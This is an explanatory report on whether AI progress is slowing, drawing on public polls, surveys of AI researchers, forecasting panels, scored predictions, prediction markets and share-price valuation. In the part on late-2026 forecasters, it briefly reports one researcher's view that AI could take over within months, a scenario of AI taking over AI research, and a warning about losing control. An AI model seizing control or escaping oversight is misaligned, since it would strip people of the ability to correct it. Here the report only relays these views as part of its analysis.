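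The results by party hint at a change that the totals don't show. In YouGov's two polls, 66% to 68% of Republicans and 71% to 77% of Democrats said that AI was moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats said so, but only 54% of Republicans. President Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI down, so some Republicans may have followed his lead. Alternatively, AP-NORC's panel or wording may have produced the gap. Only repeating the same question could show which explanation is right.

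Public opinion on AI can change quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey of about 1,300 US adults in February and March with another in June and July, in which most of the same people took part. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change well within the margin of error. Both surveys took place before September, so they can serve as a baseline if Annenberg repeats the questions. Our World in Data notes that comparable polling on AI over long periods is rare, and that most surveys capture a single moment.

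### How soon AI will reach milestones

Forecasts are better suited to measuring beliefs about pace because they leave out what people want. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the public and a panel of AI experts the same 68 forecasting questions. Stanford HAI reports that the two groups agreed only 9% of the time on questions about capability. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress than the experts 71% of the time.

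The public has already been too cautious in at least one forecast. Its median forecast for accuracy on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030 was 25 points below the experts', so it was at most 75%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored above 75%, even on the benchmark's hardest level.

The public gave a higher probability than experts did to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. There are seven of these mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and each carries a million-dollar prize. AI's proof of one of them in November made the public's forecast the better one. This probably wasn't due to insight, since the same people underestimated AI on much easier mathematics. They may not have known how hard the prize problems are, and so had little reason to rule out a quick solution.

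The public expected AI to assist with 10% of US work hours by 2030, while the experts expected 18%. (The chapter's summary gives the experts' figure as 80%, but the text and the stated gap of 8.2 percentage points both fit 18%.) The groups differed most on the long run, with experts putting the chance of a transformative technological event by 2040 about 30 percentage points higher than the public did.

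Outside the United States, pollsters have mostly asked about change in people's own lives. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 67% of respondents expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, up from 60% in 2022. In China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, the figure was above 80%. People in these countries also tend to be more excited about AI than people in North America and Europe. They may not have a different view of how fast the technology is improving, since they could expect the same models to spread more quickly.

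### Whether AI is a bubble

Polls about an AI bubble mostly ask whether people are worried about one. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble* that nearly 55% of Americans in a June 2026 poll were "very concerned" about the financial threat. In March, only 38% had told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI in general. Naming a specific danger may have prompted some of the concern in June. People can also worry about a crash that they think is unlikely.

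YouGov (2026) found in February that most Americans also think companies are investing too much in AI. Some may doubt AI's prospects and think the money is being wasted on a technology that doesn't work. Others may want to hold AI back because it works too well and threatens their jobs. The poll doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

By November, worry about an AI bubble had also appeared in the University of Michigan's long-running consumer survey. Ehsan (2026), in *Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says*, reports that sentiment improved in almost every group except the households that owned the most shares. Those households have the most to lose if AI shares fall, but they have no obvious advantage in judging AI models. The survey closed days before a severe sell-off, so its results don't reflect the reaction.

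### Why public impressions might lag

The forecasts show that the public tends to expect less of AI than experts do, but the reason is less clear. None of these polls included an experiment to test an explanation, though some of their results are relevant to the common ones.

Most people never see the best models. In Pew's February poll, 51% of US adults used no chatbot and 24% used one daily. ChatGPT was used by 44% of adults and Anthropic's Claude by 6%. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that consumers often use AI tools for free, and that free versions are frequently older or more limited. More people read the AI summaries above search results (60%) than use chatbots (49%), so for at least 11% of adults a summary may be their main contact with AI that can write. People can learn almost nothing from these summaries about whether a frontier model can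 do a week's work.

That is good evidence about exposure, but it doesn't show that exposure changes anyone's view of the pace. The Quinnipiac poll gives some reason to doubt that it does. Among Generation Z, born from 1997 on, 64% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers, but 54% of each generation said AI was moving faster than they had expected. Familiarity might still matter if people who know more about AI also expected more of it, since the two effects would cancel out.

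In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 9% of people who had not used it in the past month. But people who think well of AI are more likely to use it in the first place. Age also complicates the comparison, because Pew found that adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but people under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Annenberg interviewed most of the same people twice, so it could check whether those who started using AI between the two surveys changed their minds more than others did. A better test would be to give a random half of a panel a frontier model for a month and then ask everyone about the pace of progress.

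Another explanation is that AI is improving most in areas that few people can see. In Pew's poll, the most common use of chatbots was searching for information, at 42% of adults. If a chatbot could already find good recipes in 2024, a cook who uses it for that would notice little improvement by 2026, even if it had since learned to prove theorems. This explanation is plausible and fits the small change in answers to Ipsos's question about the past few years, but nobody has compared the impressions of, say, programmers and cooks who use the same model.

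Headlines may also affect people's answers. A disappointing product launch or a plunge in technology shares is easier to report than a change in METR's doubling time, and people who see "AI rout" in the news could reasonably conclude that something is wrong with AI. In September, news stories often used "slowdown" to mean one that AI companies were asking for, which a hurried reader could mistake for one that had already happened. To measure such effects, a pollster would have to ask the same question about pace shortly before and after the news. The AP-NORC result suggests that even a month of frightening coverage can leave answers mostly unchanged, at least when the question is whether AI is going too fast.

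## What experts and forecasters say, and how earlier slowdown claims turned out

AI researchers know far more about frontier models than the public does. When the research group AI Impacts asked them about the pace of progress, most said it had sped up during their careers. But the large surveys of researchers are two or three years old, and most of their questions are about when AI will reach distant milestones. Short-term forecasts are more informative because many can now be checked against what happened. AI's abilities have usually improved faster than forecasters expected, including in the months after well-known claims that progress had stalled.

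### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues took part, up from 738 in 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe both rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

One of their questions comes close to asking whether AI is slowing. Researchers named the area of AI they had worked in longest and said whether it had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time there. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first. The figures were 56% and 18% in 2022, and 67% and 10% in 2016. These answers are good evidence of acceleration over many years, but they would miss a recent slowdown. Someone with ten years' experience in 2023 was comparing 2013–2018 with 2018–2023, and one poor year at the end would hardly affect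 their answer. Researchers may also have moved into areas that were about to progress quickly.

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date had moved by only one year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so researchers had probably seen more progress than they expected.

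The dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When it was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Researchers who were asked for the year by which machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving gave answers 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by fixed years put the same 50% chance 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that combining the answers also requires judgement calls. If three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2035 at 10%, 10% and 70%, the average is 30% but the median is 10%. The 13-year shift is more trustworthy than either date because Grace and colleagues asked the questions and combined the answers in much the same way both times.

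AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in its newest round, in December 2024. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd points to OpenAI's solution of one such problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

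*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Like the public polls, this result shows how fast respondents think AI should advance. Researchers who expected progress to stop by itself would have little reason to want development slowed or stopped, though some may think existing systems are already dangerous enough to warrant it.

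### Whether scaling is enough

People who think AI is slowing often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas. Scaling means using more computing power and data to train bigger models.

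This claim is about how far a method can eventually go, and it is compatible with any rate of progress along the way. Current methods might improve rapidly for five more years and then stop short of human level, or improve more slowly every year and still get there by 2060. Developers can also change methods. A researcher who said in 2024 that bigger language models would never reason well could cite the reasoning models that followed as confirmation, because they needed a new kind of training. Yet progress on test scores sped up at the same time.

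The meaning of "current approaches" therefore changes over time. If it means the methods of 2024, the 76% may already have been proved right, but that would not help anyone predict the pace of AI.

### A panel that repeats its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that avoids some of these problems by asking the same people for new forecasts about once a month. It began in June 2025 and includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, 60 "superforecasters" and about 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

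The table shows some results from April and May 2026, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first two rows use METR's time horizon at 80% reliability instead of 50%. The last two use a ten-point scale of a technology's impact on society, where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8.

| Median or average forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
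|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year it reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's impact by 2040, as forecast in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's impact by 2040, as forecast in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The first two rows imply a slowdown, whether or not the experts realized it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Reaching 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months, METR's older rate, instead of the more recent four. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would then pass eight hours in autumn 2027. The median expert put that in 2030. (These are medians from separate questions, so perhaps few individuals held both views.)

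The first forecast looked likely to be too low before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, only 18 minutes below the forecast for the end of the year.

Experts on the panel were also cautious about AGI. The Institute defined it as an affordable commercial system that can outperform a professional in the top 10% of their field at nearly all the desk work in every occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median forecast for the date, if that happened, was 2050. Half of 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

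The Institute also described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. It asked experts what share of the panel would say that events most resembled this scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The Institute at first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, which is a different quantity. An expert who was certain that a quarter of the panel would choose the scenario would answer 25%, even if they saw no chance that a majority would choose it. The Institute corrected its report after critics noticed the error.

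### November 2024: disappointing new models

The first of three prominent slowdown claims came from inside the companies in November 2024, when The Information reported that some OpenAI employees were disappointed by Orion, the company's next large model. Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it was not reliably better at writing code. Bloomberg soon reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

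This was serious evidence, since the people quoted had seen models that outsiders had not, and Sutskever had done as much as anyone to popularize scaling. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied online that "there is no wall". He had also seen the models, but he had an obvious interest in denying a slowdown.

In December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2% to 24%, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 55% to 71.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and few people considered it a major advance.

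The reports were right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI. Figures the company published two years later show its pretraining loss barely improving until early 2026. But the reports were wrong to treat pretraining as the only source of progress. Reinforcement learning was taking over at the same time, and the time horizon grew faster than before.

### August 2025: the reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than this. They cited the model's mistakes and its modest lead over its predecessors. Many users were also disappointed, partly because a fault at launch sent their questions to a weaker version of the model.

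Researchers who measured GPT-5 saw little sign of a slowdown. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, in line with the existing trend. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on benchmarks by about as much as GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. People did not experience this gain as one leap because OpenAI had released several models in between.

By the end of the year, GPT-5.2 had a time horizon of about six hours, though part of the difference came from METR's revision of its tasks. The best FrontierMath score reached about 41%. Marcus was right that the product fell short of what OpenAI had led people to expect. But expectations are a poor baseline for measuring the pace of progress, and they make share prices hard to interpret for the same reason.

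Marcus's forecasts fared worse. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics. Marcus dismissed this as "pure fantasy", according to Todd. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

### November 2025: Bengio's warning

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Guardian in November 2025 that AI research might run into an unforeseen difficulty that it couldn't quickly overcome, though he thought continued progress was more likely. Investors were putting in trillions of dollars on the assumption that progress would continue at its current pace, so a stall could cause a financial crash.

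The warning was an argument about investors and did not rest on any measurement of slowing. Someone who sees a 10% chance that progress will hit a wall should still worry if everyone else is investing as if the chance were zero. The most direct reply came that same month, when Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, announced that Gemini 3 had improved on its predecessor by as much as any earlier version had, and said he saw "no walls in sight".

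AI progress has not hit a wall in the year since. The progress METR measures sped up, and so did Anthropic's internal progress. Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026, but news reports mostly attributed the fall to other causes. None of this refutes Bengio, who described a possibility and gave no date.

The failure of the two earlier claims is also weaker evidence against new ones than it looks. Both were about the same run of growth, which will end eventually, and everyone who says it is ending will be wrong until it does. The earlier cases do suggest what to check next time, such as whether the bad news concerns only one company, one training method or one product launch.

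### How forecasts compared with results

Forecasts with numbers and dates are easier to score than general claims that AI progress is slowing. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about many global risks in 2022. Four of the questions on AI now have answers. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters 9.7%. The largest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given that an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%.

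The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended each existing trend.

A survey by the AI Digest had better results. At the start of 2025 it asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals recruited through its newsletter and social media, to predict the best scores at the end of the year.

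| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

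These forecasters expected an extraordinary year and were about right. Half of them thought machines would be able to do every human task by 2030, so they are not a typical group. But Epoch AI found that the forecasters who gave later dates predicted the scores equally well.

By contrast, the Institute's panel had underestimated AI again by 2026, according to Todd, a panel member who scored its forecasts along with some made elsewhere. Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the actual score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the actual score was already 53% a year before that.

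Todd offers two explanations. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many forecasters predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters also misread low scores. After a score rises from 2% to 4%, they may expect 6% next, although an improvement of the same size can take a model from 10% to 20%.

The most aggressive forecasts, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. Leaders of AI companies were also a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb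 is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

Predictions about AI's use in the world have a more mixed record. Epoch AI reports that the AI Digest's forecasters underestimated the leading developers' revenue by almost half, but overestimated more than threefold how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. The State of AI Report (2026) graded ten of its own predictions from the previous year, most of them about business and politics, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. One miss was the prediction that a major retailer would make over 5% of its online sales through AI agents, which suggests that forecasters can overestimate how soon shoppers will use AI even if they underestimate what it can do.

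### Markets that pay out on a fact

A prediction market lets people bet on such questions. For example, a contract might pay $1 if METR publishes a time horizon above 200 hours by next June, and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 30 cents, traders collectively see about a 30% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is 50% can buy it and expect to profit.

The contract's price measures expected progress much more directly than a share price does. Its payout doesn't depend on AI companies' profits, which could grow even if the companies were only selling old models. The contract will also settle at $1 or nothing next June, whereas an overpriced share can stay overpriced for years.

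Discount rates affect prediction market prices too, at least for distant questions. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract with a 90% chance of paying $1 in five years is worth only about 70 cents today. A reader who treated that price as a probability would seriously underestimate traders' confidence. Some markets pay interest on traders' money to avoid this.

Many forecasting platforms don't use real money. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, and the site combines their answers. Manifold uses a play currency. One Manifold question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, borrows its wording from the Institute's panel and will be settled by a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis or a similar one. Traders saw a 52% chance that the share would be below 10%, which is roughly in line with the 8% share that the panel's experts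 expected. But only a small amount of play money was at stake, and the question is about adoption, so a low figure would not mean that AI had stopped improving.

It can be hard to decide whether a forecast event has occurred. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small number of general-interest questions and that disputes over the exact terms often make the answers less useful. For example, one Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a kind of Turing test and explore all of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question could stay open even after AI had transformed mathematics if nobody had tried to meet the video game requirement.

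AI systems now trade on prediction markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a startup founder says that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large US prediction market. By November, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. This ought to make market prices more accurate, but it also means that prices reflect human experts' beliefs less and less. AI systems trained on the same writing might also all make the same mistake about AI.

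### Where informed people stood in late 2026

In 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of faster growth in METR's time horizon. In November, the same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its forecasters now thought an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

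The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long been more sceptical. Epoch AI cites his earlier view that models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as sceptics predicted. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

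Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, and wants developers to pause.

Several of these changes of mind rely on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues based theirs largely on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and Mowshowitz attributes much of November's rethinking to the same report. If METR misread Anthropic's data, much of which is not public, several of these forecasts would be wrong for the same reason. Patel's change of mind is better supported, since anyone can check a proof, but mathematics may be the field where AI's advantages are greatest.

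Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond the level of any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which is 14 years away and sooner than the "multi-decade" timelines Epoch AI associated with Erdil earlier in the year.

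Erdil's position is hard to refute with benchmark scores because it doesn't predict low scores. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect AI to keep mastering benchmarks quickly and still expect full automation to come late, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of how much work remains. Decent evidence supports this view, including models' poor results on Epoch AI's office tasks and at inventing a training method. If most of the skills AI still lacks are hard for developers to score, measured progress could keep accelerating while full automation remained far off.

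Another argument is that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would fade. AI can write and test code very quickly, but large experiments still need scarce chips and take time to run, so faster researchers would spend more of their time waiting. Erdil and others have made similar arguments for years. METR's finding at Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, that AI's help makes no real difference to the pace, but it doesn't show how far the loop can go before chips limit it.

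The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects the idea of a sudden take-off. In *AI will not "launch" again* (Bryson, 2026), written in September, Bryson argues that humanity has been in an intelligence explosion for the 10,000 years since people began writing. Bryson sees AI as a continuation of that process, and war, inequality and climate as the pressing problems. Bryson does not think AI is feeble, and credits people with solving logistics problems on a previously impossible scale. Bryson and Christiano disagree about whether more capable AI will cause a break in history, and a steady rise in capability would fit Bryson's argument quite well.

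Little of this late-2026 scepticism depends on AI slowing down. In 2024 and 2025 the leading sceptics said the models were not getting much better, whereas Erdil and Bryson mostly argue about what better models will lead to.

### Who gets asked, and what they stand to gain

Half of the AI Digest's forecasters expected machines that could do every human task by 2030. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the Institute's experts said 2050 for a definition that excludes physical work. The surveys differed in timing and wording, but a gap of 17 to 20 years must partly reflect who took part, because people who subscribe to a newsletter about AI forecasting tend to think AI is very important.

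*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of a field may overrepresent optimists, since pessimists are less likely to enter it. Grace and colleagues checked a different problem, whether some groups of researchers were more likely to reply than others, and found that most replied at similar rates. This makes response bias less of a concern, but it can't correct for the absence of people who never became AI researchers because they thought AI was hopeless.

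The more familiar worry is that employees of AI companies have a financial interest in what they say, since they often own shares that are worth more if investors expect rapid progress. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control it. One signatory, the computer scientist Dawn Song, added that the pace was already accelerating. The statement also asks the US government to help develop ways of deliberately slowing AI, which would be an odd request if the aim were to promote it. Because the signatories chose to sign, their number is weak evidence of what the average employee thinks.

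Some people also have incentives to play down AI progress. Academics who work on alternatives to language models have reason to hope that language models will fail. Good Judgment, the company that organizes superforecasters, sells human forecasts, so it has a business to protect. When the Institute described superforecasters as "bullish" about AI overtaking them, the company objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary had left out the nuance in the full report. The complaint may be fair, since summaries often leave out nuance.

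Past accuracy is a better guide to a forecaster's reliability than guesses about motives. The company leaders, who had the most to gain from optimism, were only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months, while superforecasters, who had no such stake, were much too cautious. This comparison relies heavily on Todd, who writes about preparing for AGI and chose which forecasts to score. Growth was also rapid over those 18 months, so a forecaster may have been accurate only because they would have predicted rapid growth in any case.

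## Why share prices and technical progress can move apart

Forecasting a benchmark score requires judging only the technology, but investors in an AI company also have to judge its customers, its competitors and interest rates for decades to come. Its shares can therefore fall for many reasons besides slower progress, and some kinds of rapid progress can make them fall.

### The valuation formula

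The standard way to value a share is to add up all the cash that investors expect it to pay out, after marking down each year's amount at the discount rate:

price = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C₁ is next year's expected payout, C₂ is the following year's, and r is the discount rate. If payouts grow forever at a steady rate g, which must be lower than r, the sum simplifies to:

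price = C₁/(r − g)

A share that will pay $1 next year, with payouts growing 5% a year after that, is worth $33.33 at a discount rate of 8% and $25 at 9%. The higher rate cuts the price by a quarter even if the company has the same customers and AI is improving as fast as before. Growth forecasts matter just as much. If the discount rate stays at 8% and investors raise their growth forecast from 5% to 6%, the share rises from $33.33 to $50.

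At 8%, the first ten years of payouts account for only about a quarter of the $33.33, so this year's results affect the price mainly by changing what investors expect of the late 2030s and beyond. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, describe a common version of the formula that uses cash forecasts for some years and then adds a single "terminal value" for everything afterwards. They warn that small changes in the assumed profit margin, market share or life of the equipment can change the result dramatically.

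Better AI could raise both the growth rate and the discount rate, since economic theory links faster growth to higher interest rates. The share price depends on the gap between the two. If investors' expected growth rate rises from 5% to 7% and the discount rate rises from 8% to 10%, the share is still worth $33.33. If the discount rate rises to 11% instead, the share falls to $25, even though investors expect faster growth.

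Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make this argument in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* (2023) and call such forecasting futile. They add that shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone, that AI companies might not keep the profits if they succeed, and that the company that succeeds might not be listed. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 weakens the last objection, but the others still apply.

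Comparing chip shares with the rest of the market only partly corrects for changes in interest rates. A commenter on the post argued that this comparison keeps chip shares informative because rate changes affect all shares, but they affect fast-growing shares more. When the discount rate rises from 8% to 9%, a share with 5% growth loses 25% of its value, while one with 2% growth loses 14%. A rate rise would therefore make fast-growing chipmakers fall behind the market even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

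### From capability to profit

A more capable model can fail to raise a company's profits if it is no more useful to anybody, if people don't use it, if their use brings in no revenue, or if the company's costs absorb the whole gain.

A model's usefulness doesn't rise in proportion to its capability. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about one job in 100. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Improving from 50% to 80% on each step would therefore be worth almost nothing to the customer, while improving from 95% to 99% could make an impractical model reliable enough to sell.

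AI can be useful for years before companies use it widely. A company may have to retrain staff, clean up its data and reorganize its work before AI saves it any money. Economists call the result a productivity J-curve, because these early costs lower measured productivity before the benefits raise it. Wang and Chen suggest that investors may already be paying for the later gains while productivity is still near its low point. Share prices could then fall just because the gains take longer to arrive than investors had hoped.

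Whether AI use brings a company revenue depends on what it sells. If engineers halve the number of chips an AI task needs, and people respond by using AI 1.5 times as much, demand for chips falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). If use triples, demand rises by half. A chipmaker needs use to double for demand to stay the same. The technical advance is the same in all these cases, and people who use AI benefit from it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, investors had to guess whether demand for chips would rise or fall.

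Revenue can also exaggerate demand. During a shortage, customers may order twice as many chips as they need and cancel the surplus when supply recovers. A chipmaker may also invest in an AI developer that spends the money on chips from that chipmaker. If the chipmaker invests $10 billion and all of it comes back as orders, its revenue rises by $10 billion without any outside customer paying for AI. Wang and Chen consider both risks. If such revenue disappears, the chipmaker's shares should fall, but investors would have learned about past demand, not about the models.

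### Who keeps the gains

Even when AI creates enormous value, its makers may keep little of it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value of innovation in US business between 1948 and 2001. They kept about 7% of the gains at first, and competition reduced that share by about 20% a year. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

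The 2.2% figure includes only profits above an ordinary return on capital, and it is an average across a whole economy. Some companies keep far more. Even a small share can be a large sum: if AI created $10 trillion of value a year, 2.2% would be $220 billion. But investors who had paid share prices that assumed $1 trillion a year of such profits would lose money, even if they had forecast the technology perfectly.

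Rapid progress may even reduce the share of the profits that innovators keep. If competitors overtake each frontier model within three months, its developer can charge a premium only for that long. Governments could also take a share. Chow and colleagues think a state might well try to nationalize a company that developed truly transformative AI.

A company also has to recover what it spent. Wang and Chen give a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay for itself:

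yearly AI revenue ≥ capital spending / useful life + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested

Suppose a hyperscaler spends $100 billion on data centres that last five years, with running costs of $10 billion a year and a 10% cost of capital. It needs revenue of $40 billion a year to cover $20 billion of depreciation, $10 billion of running costs and $10 billion for the cost of capital. If the equipment lasts only three years, it needs about $53 billion a year. Technical progress can shorten the equipment's life, because new chips that do the same work with much less electricity may make older ones uneconomic to run. Faster progress in chips would then make the existing data centres a worse investment.

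Finally, even if all the links hold, the price may fall because investors expected more progress. Suppose a company's AI can do 20% of its customers' work, and investors expect it to do 40% next year. The company earns $1 per share for every ten percentage points, and investors pay 25 times expected profits, so the price is $100. A year later the AI can do 30% of the work. Capability has risen by half, but profits are $3 per share instead of the expected $4. If investors still pay 25 times profits, the price falls to $75. They would probably also lower their forecasts for later years, which would make the fall larger.

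### How uncertainty can cause a rise and fall

Uncertainty about a company's growth can raise its share price. At a discount rate of 8%, the share in the first example was worth $33.33 if investors were certain of 5% growth. Suppose they instead think 3% and 7% growth are equally likely. The share is worth $20 at 3% growth and $100 at 7%, so its average value is $60. If investors then learn that growth will be 5%, the price drops by 44%, even though the news matches their average forecast.

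*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) explains that Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi studied this effect in 2006. The effect means that a high share price can be reasonable for a new technology, and that the price can fall because people learn more about the technology, even if it is no worse than they thought.

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) proposed another way for prices to rise and fall even when investors are rational. When a technology is small and experimental, its failure hardly matters to someone who owns hundreds of different shares, so investors demand little extra return for the risk. If the whole economy is about to adopt the technology, its failure would hurt nearly all their investments at once. They then demand a higher return, which raises the discount rate and lowers the price.

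In their model, people try out a new technology on a small scale and adopt it everywhere if it proves productive enough. Good news raises expected profits but also makes widespread adoption more likely, which raises the discount rate. Early on, the effect on profits is stronger, so prices rise. Shortly before widespread adoption, the effect on the discount rate becomes stronger, so prices fall even though the technology is doing better than ever.

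Investors in the model can't profit by predicting this fall, because they don't know which technologies will succeed. They earn a fair return on average across all technologies. The pattern stands out only in hindsight, when historians look at the technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found some of the expected signs in the internet boom. Between 1997 and 2002, Nasdaq shares became twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market, and their volatility tripled.

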